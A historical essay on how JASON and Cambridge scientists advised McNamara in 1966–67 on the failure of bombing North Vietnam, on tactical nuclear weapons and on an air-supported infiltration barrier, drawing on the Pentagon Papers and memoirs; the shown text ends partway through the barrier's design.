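# JASON scientists and the Vietnam electronic barrier: a case of influence from inside

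## What was JASON, and how did it come to study the Vietnam War?

JASON is a group of academic scientists, most of them physicists, who choose their own members and have advised the United States government since about 1960. In the summer of 1966, the Jasons (as members are usually called) joined a circle of professors from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a secret study of the Vietnam War for Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. They told him that the bombing of North Vietnam was failing and proposed instead a barrier of mines, sensors and air strikes across the routes that carried North Vietnamese soldiers and supplies south. McNamara adopted the barrier plan, the armed services reshaped it, and the bombing continued. The study became public in 1971, and students and fellow physicists then turned on those who had given the advice. The case bears mainly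 on influence from inside, which means trying to change what an institution does by advising or working for it rather than pressing it from outside.

### How JASON worked

JASON grew out of a practice that American physicists began early in the Cold War. From 1948 on, as Holbrow recounts in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (2006), groups of a few dozen left their universities for two or three months, often in the summer, to work on one large defence problem. Most had helped to build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos or radar at MIT during the Second World War, so they knew one another and many of the officers, and they expected people to act on their proposals. The government got talent that the services lacked. The scientists kept their university posts and had less stake than the officers in which service got the money.

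Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist who later helped to start the Vietnam study, directed several of these summer studies. He firmly believed in recruiting only the best people, giving them a big problem, and leaving them alone. A study he led in 1952 made the case for the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of Arctic radar stations that President Truman ordered despite opposition from the air force leadership. But a service could also block a study's recommendations. In 1951 a Caltech study called Project Vista recommended small nuclear weapons for the army. Its air force sponsors refused to accept the report and got rid of the copies, and because the work was secret, the participants could not take their case to the public.

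The influence of such studies shrank in the 1960s as the services built up analysts of their own. The Defense Department still wanted independent technical advice, though, and in 1960 it began to pay for JASON. Ienna and Turchetti (2023), in *JASON in Europe*, describe a committee of five senior physicists at the top (Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Charles Townes, John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner) and, beneath them, younger theorists such as Marvin Goldberger and Murray Gell-Mann. The wife of one of the physicists suggested the name, after the leader of the Argonauts. (The story that it stands for the months from July to November is hearsay.)

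The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, funded JASON. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit Pentagon contractor, handled the contract and provided office support. JASON was cheap, at about half a million dollars a year by the mid-1960s, according to Ienna and Turchetti. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who directed ARPA from 1961 to 1963 and then became president of IDA, put ARPA's whole budget at some $300 million a year in his interview with Aaserud (1991), *Jack P. Ruina*. He had very little to do with JASON while he directed ARPA.

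Seymour Deitchman's *An Insider's Account* gives the fullest description of how JASON chose what to study. Deitchman, an IDA staff member who worked with the Jasons in 1966, wrote down his recollections almost forty years later and warned readers about his memory. Each year ARPA set aside a block of money. At a few meetings during the academic year, officials briefed the Jasons on problems where the Defense Department thought scientific advice might help, and the Jasons then chose what to work on for about six weeks in the summer. They had to clear the choice with the department, which authorised the secret briefings, but Deitchman knew of no topic that it had turned down. Ruina similarly recalled that the government set tasks for the rest of IDA, while somebody had to talk JASON into taking a problem on. The members were therefore free to refuse problems, but they had less freedom to define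 them, since most of what they knew about the Pentagon's difficulties came from the Pentagon.

The Jasons carried weight partly because they were distinguished scientists. Ienna and Turchetti cite a count by the writer Ann Finkbeiner, who found that of about a hundred Jasons over the years, forty-three had entered the National Academy of Sciences and eleven had won Nobel Prizes. Ruina thought that JASON gave far more value per dollar than most defence research and was good at exposing bad technical ideas, but had little influence on policy or the direction of large programmes. He thought its main service was to train scientists who later mattered in defence policy as individuals. Most of its work in his time concerned defence against ballistic missiles, such as how to distinguish a warhead from a decoy by radar. It was far from routine for the group to report to the Secretary of Defense on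 whether the main strategy of a current war was working.

The Jasons took up Vietnam gradually before 1966. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, found in the group's papers that counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrilla forces, appeared on its agenda more and more often from 1964. That spring the physicist William Nierenberg headed a new panel on the subject, and over the summer the writer Bernard Fall lectured the members on Vietnamese history and culture. When the panel finished its report in 1965, an ARPA official wanted the Jasons' explicit consent before he distributed it, because he thought the subject would expose them to criticism. Even so, Bridger counts only six of more than forty JASON publications in 1965 and 1966 that clearly concerned the war. Most of the rest dealt with nuclear weapons and missiles.

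### The war in early 1966

Vietnam had been divided since 1954, with a demilitarized zone (DMZ) near the 17th parallel. A communist government in Hanoi ruled the North. In the South, the United States supported an anti-communist government in Saigon against a guerrilla movement, the Viet Cong, and growing numbers of regular North Vietnamese troops. Those troops and many of their supplies came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths that bypassed the DMZ by running mostly through Laos, to the west.

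In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, its bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The campaign was meant partly for interdiction, which meant attacking the enemy's routes to keep men and supplies from reaching the battlefield. It was also meant to put pressure on Hanoi by gradually increasing the damage, in the hope that Hanoi would decide the war in the South was not worth it and agree to negotiate. McNamara wanted to escalate in small steps, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, never fully accepted this approach and repeatedly asked for a much heavier attack. Even the restrained campaign involved 25,000 sorties (flights by individual aircraft) and 63,000 tons of bombs in 1965 alone, according to figures Bridger takes from the historian John Lewis Gaddis.

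McNamara's doubts are clear in *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. In July 1965 John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who helped him most with war strategy, wrote in a draft memo that even 200,000 to 400,000 American troops might give only an even chance of winning by 1968. In November the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency sent McNamara a mostly discouraging appraisal of the bombing. McNamara pressed for a pause in the bombing, partly to give Hanoi a last chance to save face and partly to prepare the American public for the escalation that would follow if Hanoi did not take it. The pause began on 24 December 1965 and lasted 37 days. Nothing came of it, and the bombing resumed on 31 January 1966.

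Four days later the intelligence agencies estimated that heavier bombing, even of North Vietnam's fuel stores, would not stop Hanoi from supporting a bigger war in the South. The Joint Chiefs still wanted the fuel stores bombed, and on 1 March they called this the most important step not yet approved. McNamara supported the idea by the end of the month, and the President agreed late in May. So McNamara was still recommending heavier bombing that spring, even as he asked scientists for other ideas.

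### The first proposals for a barrier

The idea of a barrier reached the Pentagon in January 1966 in a memo from Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School, who occasionally wrote to McNaughton with suggestions about the war. Fisher proposed blocking the routes from North to South with a line of barbed wire, mines and chemicals across the DMZ and the neighbouring strip of Laos. Aircraft would drop most of it, since the terrain was too rugged for ordinary construction and a building crew could expect fierce opposition. Fisher wanted the barrier to replace the bombing of the North. He argued that the bombing had not broken Hanoi's will, and he wrote at length on the political advantages of an alternative.

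About six weeks later McNaughton sent McNamara a lightly revised version of the memo, mostly softening it. Fisher had seen some evidence that the bombing had stiffened Hanoi's resolve, but McNaughton wrote that there was none. He kept the arguments that the bombing had not demonstrably cut the flow of men and supplies, and that future bombing could not be expected to hold North Vietnam's help below what the Viet Cong needed.

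The proposal McNamara received called for a barrier on the ground from the sea to the Mekong River, about 160 miles in a straight line. It would have minefields, barbed wire, walls, ditches and military strongpoints, with a chemically defoliated strip on each side. In Laos the United States would try to legitimize a zone perhaps ten miles wide by leasing the land, paying compensation or winning international approval. Bombing would continue only inside that zone, in support of the construction, or as interdiction until the barrier was finished. McNaughton also suggested a public promise to stop all bombing of the North once infiltration, and resistance to the barrier, had ended. This commitment was weaker than it may look, because its timing depended on Hanoi's behaviour.

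The surviving papers do not show what McNamara thought of the memo. He evidently asked the Joint Chiefs about the idea, because on 24 March they asked Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander of US forces in the Pacific (CINCPAC), for his comments. Sharp recommended against it on 7 April. He wrote that building and defending such a barrier would take seven to eight American divisions, and that it might need three and a half to four years to become fully operational. It would also strain supply lines all over Southeast Asia and tie the troops down in a static defence. The Pentagon's historians call his reply an "exaggerated catalog of problems", which may be fair, but he was assessing a barrier defended by soldiers, which was roughly what the memo had described. His reply gave anyone who still wanted a barrier a strong reason to look for one that needed few troops. Meanwhile, the Army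 had started a programme in March, presumably at McNamara's direction, to develop devices for blocking trails and deliver them for testing within six to nine months.

### The offer from Cambridge

While Sharp's staff was working on its estimate, a group of professors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was looking for a way to change the course of the war. Its central figure was George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser and had campaigned for Lyndon Johnson in 1964. In January 1966 he wrote to Johnson, urging him to de-escalate and have American forces hold secure enclaves around Saigon and along the coast. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent a reply that Kistiakowsky found deliberately insulting. Kistiakowsky then gathered like-minded colleagues into the Cambridge Discussion Group. Its members included Zacharias; Jerome Wiesner of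 MIT, who had advised President Kennedy on science; and the Harvard economist Carl Kaysen, who had worked in Kennedy's White House. Another member, John Kenneth Galbraith, assured Johnson that the group's purpose was "assistance and not criticism".

That spring Kistiakowsky, Kaysen, Wiesner and Zacharias offered to organise a summer study of the technical side of the war. According to the Pentagon's historians, they approached Adam Yarmolinsky, who worked for McNaughton. McNamara liked the plan, and on 16 April he wrote to Zacharias, formally asking him to arrange a study of "technical possibilities in relation to our military operations in Vietnam". Zacharias had already invited Gell-Mann the day before, explaining that he and his colleagues were troubled by the escalation and the deaths and hoped to find military alternatives that would cost less and make a political settlement more likely.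 The draft proposal he enclosed was more neutral. It said the study would improve the chances of "achieving military objectives", and it listed escalation among the options to be studied, along with present policy and de-escalation.

Some people who wanted the war to end had little faith in the plan. George Rathjens, who headed a division of IDA, told Kistiakowsky in April that he felt he was "an instrument for a policy with which I am very much in disagreement". He had nearly resigned over the bombing, and could not tell whether he was staying to influence things or because it was easier. Kistiakowsky answered that he felt the same way about Vietnam and doubted that the study would produce anything useful, but wrote that he would take part because "I know of no obviously better alternative".

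On 26 April McNamara told McNaughton, who was to oversee the work, what the scientists should look into. The list began with "a 'fence' across the infiltration trails" and also included warning systems, night reconnaissance, night-vision devices, defoliation and weapons for denying an area to the enemy. It is consistent with the memo McNaughton had sent McNamara some weeks earlier, and the Pentagon's historians treat McNamara's instruction as the point when the study group officially received the barrier idea.

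Accounts differ on who started the study. The Pentagon's historians credit the four professors but add that the idea may have come from inside the Pentagon. Deitchman remembered it as the initiative of the Jasons, who he said were troubled by the endless bombing, thought they could help the country find a way out, and used Kistiakowsky to ask McNamara whether he would welcome their help. In a memoir quoted by an activist blog (bfeldman68, 2008), Kaysen recalled that he, Wiesner and Kistiakowsky had persuaded McNamara. A later post on the same blog (bfeldman68, 2018) quotes Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, in which McNamara comes home from Vietnam in November 1965 wanting fresh ideas and Kaysen visits him twice in December. These accounts are compatible. If McNamara was looking for ideas and Kaysen, a former White House official, brought him some, each could honestly remember having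 started the study.

The origin of the barrier is much less doubtful. The client suggested the idea, and the scientists worked out how it might be done. Zacharias's mid-April draft did mention "geographical barriers" and the possibility of sealing off South Vietnam, more than a week before McNamara drew up his list. But by then the Cambridge professors had been meeting Pentagon officials, and Bridger includes a barrier among the subjects of those talks. Fisher's memo was three months old, and the Joint Chiefs and Admiral Sharp had both dealt with the idea. Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, who designed the barrier, wrote in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (1966) that their scheme was "in concept not very different from what has already been suggested elsewhere", and that what was new was its scale and the plan to keep improving it.

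### The summer study of 1966

While the Cambridge professors were planning their study, Nierenberg was using JASON's spring meeting on the West Coast to put together a panel on technical ways to interrupt traffic on the Trail. The two efforts merged, and people began to call the Cambridge contingent "Jason East". The Pentagon placed the contract with IDA, for work through its JASON Division, so the whole study became known as the Jason Summer Study. Kistiakowsky, Kaysen, Wiesner and Zacharias had, however, organised their part of it independently of JASON. Many of the Jasons shared the Cambridge professors' unease. Goldberger, who had chaired JASON's steering committee until that year, called the American military involvement "completely immoral", Ienna and Turchetti report, and his successor, Hal Lewis, looked for ways to bring such concerns into the group's work.

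The overlap has confused later writers about who wrote which report. Bridger names Kaysen and another Harvard professor, E. Bright Wilson, as supervisors of the report on the bombing. Ienna and Turchetti credit that report to fifteen JASON scientists, including Gell-Mann. But the title page of the barrier report lists fifteen names, with Gell-Mann's third, so Ienna and Turchetti probably confused the two reports.

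The study opened on 13 June 1966 at Dana Hall, a girls' school in Wellesley, near Boston. For ten days senior officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed the participants on all aspects of the war. The group grew to 67 people, made up of 47 scientists and scholars and 20 members of IDA's staff. The organisers offered a consulting fee of $150 a day, according to a letter that bfeldman68 quotes. In a memo of 24 June to Zacharias and others, one participant, Lederman, asked whether they should bring in physiologists and biochemists and see if an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project might produce "an effective system in time to stop this war", but no effort of that size followed.

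After the briefings the participants split into four sub-groups, which were to treat their subjects from a technical rather than a political point of view. Deitchman had just spent two years as the Pentagon's special assistant for counterinsurgency and knew what equipment was available. He recalled sketching the basic scheme of the barrier one afternoon at the school with five Jasons, including Henry Kendall, Fredrik Zachariasen and George Zweig. By his account, the main session then ran from early July to the middle of August at the University of California in Santa Barbara, in a dormitory that was empty for the summer. Bridger mentions only two sessions of two weeks each, both at Dana Hall. The two accounts are consistent if the group started at Wellesley, moved to California, and returned to Dana Hall on 15 August, a date that bfeldman68 takes from a book on the study.

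On 29 June, just after the briefings ended, American aircraft finally struck the fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong, and the first reports were jubilant. By the end of July the bombing had destroyed 70 per cent of North Vietnam's large-scale fuel storage, but the trucks kept running. Hanoi had begun scattering its fuel in drums and small buried tanks a year earlier, and tankers that could no longer use the docks at Haiphong unloaded into barges offshore. The Pentagon's historians describe the fuel campaign as the last major escalation of the air war that McNamara recommended, and he was watching it fail during the weeks when the scientists were writing.

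They delivered four reports at the end of August. One covered the effects of the bombing, one the enemy's logistics and manpower, and one the barrier, and the last was a summary with recommendations. Four of the scientists also studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in a separate paper. The Pentagon gave copies of the four reports to only two people outside McNamara's office: General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy at the White House.

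## What did the scientists say about bombing and nuclear weapons?

### The first bombing study

*The Effects of US Bombing in North Vietnam* opens with the scientists' main finding that, as of July 1966, the bombing "had had no measurable direct effect" on how well Hanoi could wage and supply the war in the South on its existing scale. The scientists had done no fieldwork and relied on the intelligence agencies' data on bomb damage, foreign aid and the traffic going south. Most of their argument concerned what those data meant taken together. The Pentagon's historians quoted it at length in *The Air War in North Vietnam, Volume I*.

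North Vietnam was a poor target for bombers because it was largely a country of subsistence farmers. Its few factories made little of military value. It supported the war in the South mainly by providing soldiers and by passing on weapons and ammunition from the Soviet Union and China, so the scientists called it a "logistic funnel". The amount of supplies needed was also small. The designers of the barrier, working that same summer, took 180 tons a day by truck as a likely upper limit, about seventy loads for a two-and-a-half-ton truck. The transport network could carry many times what the war required, so American aircraft could destroy much of it without reducing the flow. The North Vietnamese repaired roads, railway yards, communications and radar, but they did not try to rebuild storage depots and abandoned their barracks, apparently because they could do without them.

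Hanoi could also pass the cost of the bombing on to the Soviet Union and China. Intelligence analysts put the damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966. In 1965 alone, Hanoi had received an estimated $250 million to $400 million in aid from the two countries. The figures are not directly comparable, since most of the aid was military and the damage had built up over sixteen months. But the economic aid alone was $100 million to $150 million, still more than the damage. Moscow had sent almost nothing between 1962 and 1964, and the scientists thought the bombing had encouraged it to send more.

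Air commanders said the results were poor because civilians had kept them away from the best targets. Their complaint had some basis. Early in 1966 the CIA estimated that almost 80 per cent of the North's modern industry and 75 per cent of its people were in effect off limits, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972). The scientists agreed that the restrictions had weakened the campaign, but doubted that lifting them would help much. Mining the harbours and flying more sorties would make it harder and more expensive for Hanoi to move supplies, but Hanoi would probably still move them.

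The CIA was less sure, according to *The Air War in North Vietnam, Volume II*. In January 1967 its analysts judged an unlimited bombing campaign the most promising option. They thought that if bombing could cut railway capacity by a third and road capacity by a quarter, and keep them at those levels, the North could not meet its minimum daily needs, and Hanoi might in the long run have to rethink the war. It was very uncertain whether bombing could do this, and nobody had yet tried such a campaign.

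The campaign's other aim was to put pressure on Hanoi's leaders, and here the scientists objected to the reasoning as much as to the results. Officials assumed that the damage, added to the fighting in the South, would eventually change those leaders' minds. Analysts had plenty of data on the damage but no method for predicting how it would affect Hanoi's decisions. They mostly did not try to predict this, because they assessed the bombing and the ground war separately. The scientists concluded that there was "no firm basis" for judging whether any amount of bombing the United States could manage would achieve its objectives.

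The scientists also argued that planners had ignored a well-documented historical pattern: a direct attack on a society tends to strengthen support for its government and make people more determined to resist. Their own evidence from North Vietnam was mixed. The bombing had aroused patriotic feeling, but evacuation had split families and probably damaged morale. The country's leaders seemed to be watching the war in the South and willing to endure heavier bombing as long as they thought they could win there. The scientists said only that no tangible effect on Hanoi's will had appeared, and they granted that one could speculate that more bombing must eventually have an effect. Their case that the bombing had failed to stop supplies was stronger, because they could explain why.

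McNaughton heard the results before McNamara did. Deitchman, who was there, remembered him as unhappy. The data on enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain for McNaughton to tell whether his strategy was winning, and he took this as a failure of the study. As Deitchman remembered it, the uncertainty did not make McNaughton want to rethink the strategy. This is a little odd, because he had told McNamara earlier that year that there was no evidence the bombing was bringing Hanoi closer to giving up. But the scientists had left him room to react this way. They thought a government with no evidence for its strategy should look for another one, and an official who already had a strategy could reply that nobody had refuted it.

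For the study, Deitchman had written a short paper on the wider strategy of attrition, in which each side tries to destroy the other's forces faster than they can be replaced. He argued that the United States could not win such a war in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese and Viet Cong started most of the fighting, so when their losses exceeded their recruitment, they could fight less and keep their losses to a level that the young men reaching military age would replace.

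McNamara needed less persuading. By Deitchman's account, when the scientists came to brief him, he told them he had already read the report and said that all the money spent on bombing did not seem to be getting results. He used much of the analysis in his 14 October memo to the President.

### The second look, December 1967

In 1967 President Johnson allowed the air commanders much of what they had asked for. American aircraft began mining inland and coastal waters in late February, bombed the Thai Nguyen steelworks in March, and attacked the Haiphong power plants and two fighter airfields in April. JASON then called back many of the 1966 participants for another study. They judged that American aircraft had now struck virtually every target of even remote significance, apart from a few in Hanoi and Haiphong, and that almost all modern industrial output had stopped. This made it much harder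 to blame the bombing's poor results on restrictions.

The scientists reported in mid-December 1967, by which time McNamara had decided to leave the Pentagon. They found that as of October 1967 the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to mount and support operations in the South. Their earlier finding was nearly the same but had included the word "direct". More than 86,000 men had gone south in 1966. The bombing had done more than $370 million in measurable damage, but North Vietnam's allies had made up for this more than four times over, with about $1 billion in military aid and just under $600 million in economic aid. The North had to divert between 300,000 and 600,000 people, many of them part-time, to repairs and other work caused by the bombing, but most came from farms that had labour to spare. The scientists judged that North Vietnam was a stronger military power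 than before the bombing began.

McNamara had asked them to judge the bombing by the three objectives he had set out in August. The first was to reduce infiltration or make it more expensive. The second was to raise morale in South Vietnam. The scientists agreed that the bombing had done this, but only briefly, because people's spirits rose with each escalation and sank as the new raids became routine. The third was to show Hanoi's leaders that they would suffer for continuing the war. They had certainly suffered, but the scientists found no sign that it had weakened their determination. Hanoi was still sending thousands of young people abroad for higher education, which the scientists took as evidence that it was confident of the outcome.

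The scientists also tried to design a better bombing campaign. They examined nine strategies, including mining the ports, attacking the dikes, and combinations of attacks on roads and railways, and reported that they were "unable to devise a bombing campaign in the North" that would reduce the flow of men. Some of the plans would do more damage, but none would bring the flow down to anywhere near the minimum that the war in the South required.

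In *The Air War in North Vietnam, Volume II*, the Pentagon's historians called the second of JASON's two studies, from December 1967, "probably the most categorical rejection of bombing" by any official or semi-official group, before or since. Later writers have sometimes mistakenly applied the phrase to the 1966 report.

The study had weaknesses. Paul Warnke, who had taken over McNaughton's job, sent parts of it back so that the scientists could remove errors of logic. The word "measurable" was also a problem. That autumn another Pentagon group, with members from the Joint Staff and Warnke's office, studied what would happen if the bombing stopped. They noted that the United States could not detect a rise in infiltration until four to six months after it happened, and they thought the intelligence too uncertain to show whether the bombing was limiting Hanoi's effort. A modest effect could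 therefore easily have gone unnoticed, but a large one is less likely to have been missed, since the flow had greatly increased during the bombing.

Warnke forwarded the final version on 3 January 1968, with copies to the Secretary of State, the Joint Chiefs and Admiral Sharp. The Chiefs had told McNamara a few weeks earlier that they still believed in the bombing.

### The nuclear weapons study

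Four Jasons wrote the separate paper on nuclear weapons: Freeman Dyson, a physicist in Princeton; Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright of the University of Chicago; and Steven Weinberg, then at Harvard. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, traced the study to an informal party, probably in the spring of 1966, where a senior officer with access to President Johnson said it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the other side guessing. The scientists could not tell whether he was joking. In Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, an interview recorded in 1998, Dyson named the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who was then advising Johnson. If Dyson remembered correctly, the remark may well have been a joke, since Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, describes Taylor as more doubtful than some other commanders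 that the United States would need nuclear weapons.

Deitchman often heard military planners speak of closing the Mu Gia pass, on the border between North Vietnam and Laos, with "a few nukes". The road there ran along a steep hillside. American aircraft bombed the area constantly but rarely hit the road, and when they did, the North Vietnamese soon repaired it.

Weinberg wanted nothing to do with the war, but the idea of using nuclear weapons in it appalled him. In a commentary for the Nautilus Institute, the research group that obtained the study's release, he explained that the four deliberately left out ethics because raising it would have made readers doubt their impartiality. He also admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He would not have helped write the study if he had expected different ones. He maintained that the analysis was honest,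 and readers can at least check it, because the four showed their assumptions and labelled their guesses.

*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) covers only tactical use, meaning strikes on military targets in the area of the ground fighting, with civilians spared as far as possible. Dyson, Gomer and their colleagues spent a combined three months on the study and called almost all their conclusions tentative.

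The scientists first assumed that only the United States would use nuclear weapons. They judged that bridges, airfields and missile sites would be good targets, but that troops moving in small groups under the trees would not, because American forces had trouble finding them and a bigger bomb would not make them easier to find. In one exercise, the crew of a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over targets that included an infantry company and an artillery battery, and found none of them.

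The scientists wrote that nuclear explosions could block the mountain trails by flattening the forest across them, but that "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, because one foot seemed too low and a hundred too high. At that rate, 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day. Even after several hundred large explosions, they could reopen a substantial part of the network in a month or two.

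Radioactive fallout would not close the routes either. Suppose that explosions spread Y megatons' worth of radioactive products evenly over a strip L miles long, and that T days later a man walks across it at V miles an hour. His radiation dose, in units called rem, is roughly

60,000 × Y ÷ (L × V × T^1.2)

The width of the fallout strip doesn't affect the dose a man receives crossing it, because a wider strip takes longer to cross but has thinner fallout. One megaton for every 20 miles of front would give him 40 rem if he crossed at three miles an hour two weeks after the explosion. Dyson and colleagues reckoned that he could cross twice at that dose without noticing any effects, so an effective barrier would need at least this much. Maintaining it along 100 miles for a year would take 130 megatons. The fallout would also drift, and people living 200 miles away would receive about 400 rem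 over the year if the wind blew towards them half the time. The barrier would therefore threaten the lives of everyone living within 200 miles.

The remaining option was a nuclear version of Rolling Thunder. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, had estimated that one nuclear weapon was equivalent to about twelve ordinary sorties. On that basis the campaign would need some 3,000 weapons a year, and porters and bicycles would still get through. RAND had also run war games in which nuclear weapons were far more effective. In one of them, 208 weapons killed 140,000 enemy troops in thirty days, but only because 310,000 men had marched through the mountain passes within a few days of each other. Dyson and colleagues thought RAND's results were probably ten times too favourable. They expected that any of these games would end in stalemate if played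 over years against an enemy who hid in the forest.

The scientists then considered what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave nuclear weapons to the other side. American forces depended on fourteen large bases, which contained about seventy target areas full of men, aircraft and stores. Guerrillas already came close to the edges of these bases on foot. If they could fire about a hundred ten-kiloton weapons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, into the bases in a coordinated attack, American fighting power in Vietnam would be "essentially annihilated". China did not have enough weapons for this, but the Soviet Union did, and porters could carry light ones down the Trail in a few months. Even one explosion at each of three bases might kill 5,000 Americans, as many as were then dying in the war each year. The scientists also warned that guerrillas elsewhere would want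 such weapons after seeing them work, and named the locks of the Panama Canal as an easy target. They judged that the political effects of American first use would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

The argument about retaliation depends on Moscow being willing to supply the weapons for it. Dyson and colleagues thought Moscow would be under strong pressure to respond but admitted that fear of a general war might stop it. American leaders seem to have worried about retaliation less than the scientists did. According to Tannenwald, McGeorge Bundy later recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons. Bundy also thought that nuclear strikes on ports, bridges, railways and airfields might have killed fewer people than the war did. The scientists also argued that nuclear weapons would not win the war even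 if nobody retaliated.

### Did the nuclear study change anything?

Deitchman believed that the study influenced the government's thinking on nuclear weapons. He heard the four scientists present their results to the other participants at the end of the summer of 1966. Back at the Pentagon that autumn, he no longer heard any talk of using nuclear weapons, and he inferred that McNamara had ended the talk or refused to consider the idea. But he could not remember anyone discussing the subject when the scientists met McNamara, who asked mainly about the barrier. Levi, in *JASON’s Tactical Lessons*, also wrote that the government shelved the nuclear option after the study, but granted that nobody knows how seriously it had considered the option. Both Deitchman and Levi inferred the study's effect from the order of events.

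Others who might have known could not confirm it. Harold Brown, a former Pentagon research director, wrote in 2003 that he did not recall a briefing on the study and was sure he would have remembered one, though he agreed with what he had now read of it. Deitchman pointed out that John Foster had replaced Brown as research director around the time of the study, so Brown's memory is weak evidence that no briefing took place. Hal Lewis, who chaired JASON in 1966, said the study had been no big deal. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether the study had any effect.

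Talk of using nuclear weapons resumed early in 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged the American Marine base at Khe Sanh, near the DMZ. On 1 February General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, cabled Admiral Sharp and General William Westmoreland, the commander in South Vietnam, about nuclear options in case the base could not hold out. The military also drew up a plan called Fracture Jaw. *The Absolute Weapon* (Prados, 2018) describes it as a project to deploy tactical nuclear weapons in South Vietnam. Rumours reached Congress, partly because four nuclear scientists had gone to Vietnam, though according to *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007) they went to study the barrier. The United States did not carry out the plans, but documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Nixon's advisers looked at nuclear options again the next year.

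McNamara or someone on his staff may have read the study and used it in an argument that left no record. But there may have been no decision for it to change. Tannenwald, who searched the record for both presidencies, found that American leaders never came close to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. She attributes this partly to the risk of a wider war and partly to a taboo on using nuclear weapons first, which was strong well before the Jasons wrote. She still counts their study as one of only two sustained critiques of the idea. The other was an October 1964 memo by George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department.

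The Pentagon declassified the study in December 2002, after the Nautilus Institute had spent nineteen years trying to get it released. But the titles of JASON reports were not secret, so for decades people could find out that Dyson and Weinberg had written about tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, while neither man was free to explain that they had argued against using them.

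## How was the barrier meant to work?

The barrier interested McNamara more than anything else the scientists brought him at the end of August 1966, and Deitchman remembered him as already inclined to try it. The design runs to about sixty pages. Deitchman and colleagues called it a preliminary concept and claimed only to show that the idea was generally feasible and how much effort it would take.

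The designers chose what they called the "more prosaic task" of combining equipment that was already in production or close to it, so that a first system could start working about a year after approval. Spending the summer inventing mines and sensors would have made better use of some of their talents, but the inventions might have taken two or three years, and by then the war might have changed so much that a barrier no longer mattered.

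The barrier's designers expected the war to last for years. North Vietnam was sending men and supplies to large enemy units in the highlands of South Vietnam, where American casualties were likely to stay high. If a barrier cut that flow enough, those units would have to fight less, and guerrillas elsewhere in the South might become discouraged. The United States would also gain time to set up a border defence that South Vietnam could later run by itself. They wanted so little to get through that it would probably not meet the enemy's needs, which was a demanding standard because the war in the South needed little from outside.

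Another team spent the summer studying a physical fence along the border. It never finished a report, but it found that the terrain was extreme, that enemy troops were everywhere and skilled at ambush, and that a fence would need more American soldiers. The barrier's designers therefore relied on aircraft to lay the mines, drop the sensors, monitor them and carry out the strikes. This also met most of Admiral Sharp's objection that a barrier would tie down troops.

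### What the designers knew about the Trail

The designers questioned generals, intelligence analysts, the American ambassador to Laos, an air force captain who had been responsible for road-watching there, and a geologist who had spent months studying prisoners' accounts and aerial photographs. Their answers conflicted on whether trucks drove with their lights on, whether the depots along the trails were well stocked with food, and whether military supplies came through Cambodia. The designers suspected that many of these statements were true of some part of the Trail at some time, and they based their description on "a sort of consensus".

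According to that consensus, the soldiers mostly walked and the supplies mostly went by truck. A battalion marched in companies or platoons about a day apart, on trails three to six feet wide, and each man carried 60 to 70 pounds. Rest camps were spaced every eight to ten kilometres, each with a small staff that provided food and guides. There were many trails, but most units seemed to use only two. One went straight through the middle of the DMZ, and the other touched its north-west corner before turning south through Laos.

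The trucks drove at night, at five to ten miles an hour, usually in convoys of about ten. When aircraft approached, the drivers stopped or turned off the road, and in some places there was a hiding place every half kilometre. About 600 trucks were operating in Laos at any time, and as many as 60,000 people kept the system running. Cutting the route at a single point would not stop it. Seven bypasses led around the Mu Gia pass alone, and porters with packs and bicycles could, with enough effort, replace the trucks entirely. The designers concluded that only an attack on a wide area could work.

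American aircraft were already attacking the Trail. They flew about 5,000 sorties a month over southern Laos in 1966, ten times as many as the year before, and had forced most trucks to travel at night. One operation near the South Vietnamese border had destroyed about 1,400 trucks by mid-August. But enough trucks still got through to support the war, and the attacks hardly affected men on foot.

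The designers acknowledged gaps in their knowledge. Estimates of the traffic ranged from 30 to 300 tons a day by truck and from 4,500 to 7,000 men a month. Nobody could tell them how the North Vietnamese commanded the network or kept its accounts, though they thought extensive accounts obviously existed. They had not seen a ground-level photograph of the relevant trails. This mattered because the mines had to match the colour of the soil or leaves, and the whole scheme depended on how easily people could find and clear them.

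### The zone against people on foot

The zone against people on foot would start just south of the DMZ and run west into Laos, covering about 100 by 20 kilometres. Almost nobody lived there, and steep valleys limited the alternative paths. The designers also considered the mountains between North Vietnam and Laos. A barrier there would have kept all of Laos on the American side, but it would have been longer, farther from American bases and easier for the North Vietnamese to oppose. At the eastern end of the chosen zone, troops could man a fence down to the sea if necessary. To the west, the designers counted on the Laotian army to hold the plain along the Mekong River.

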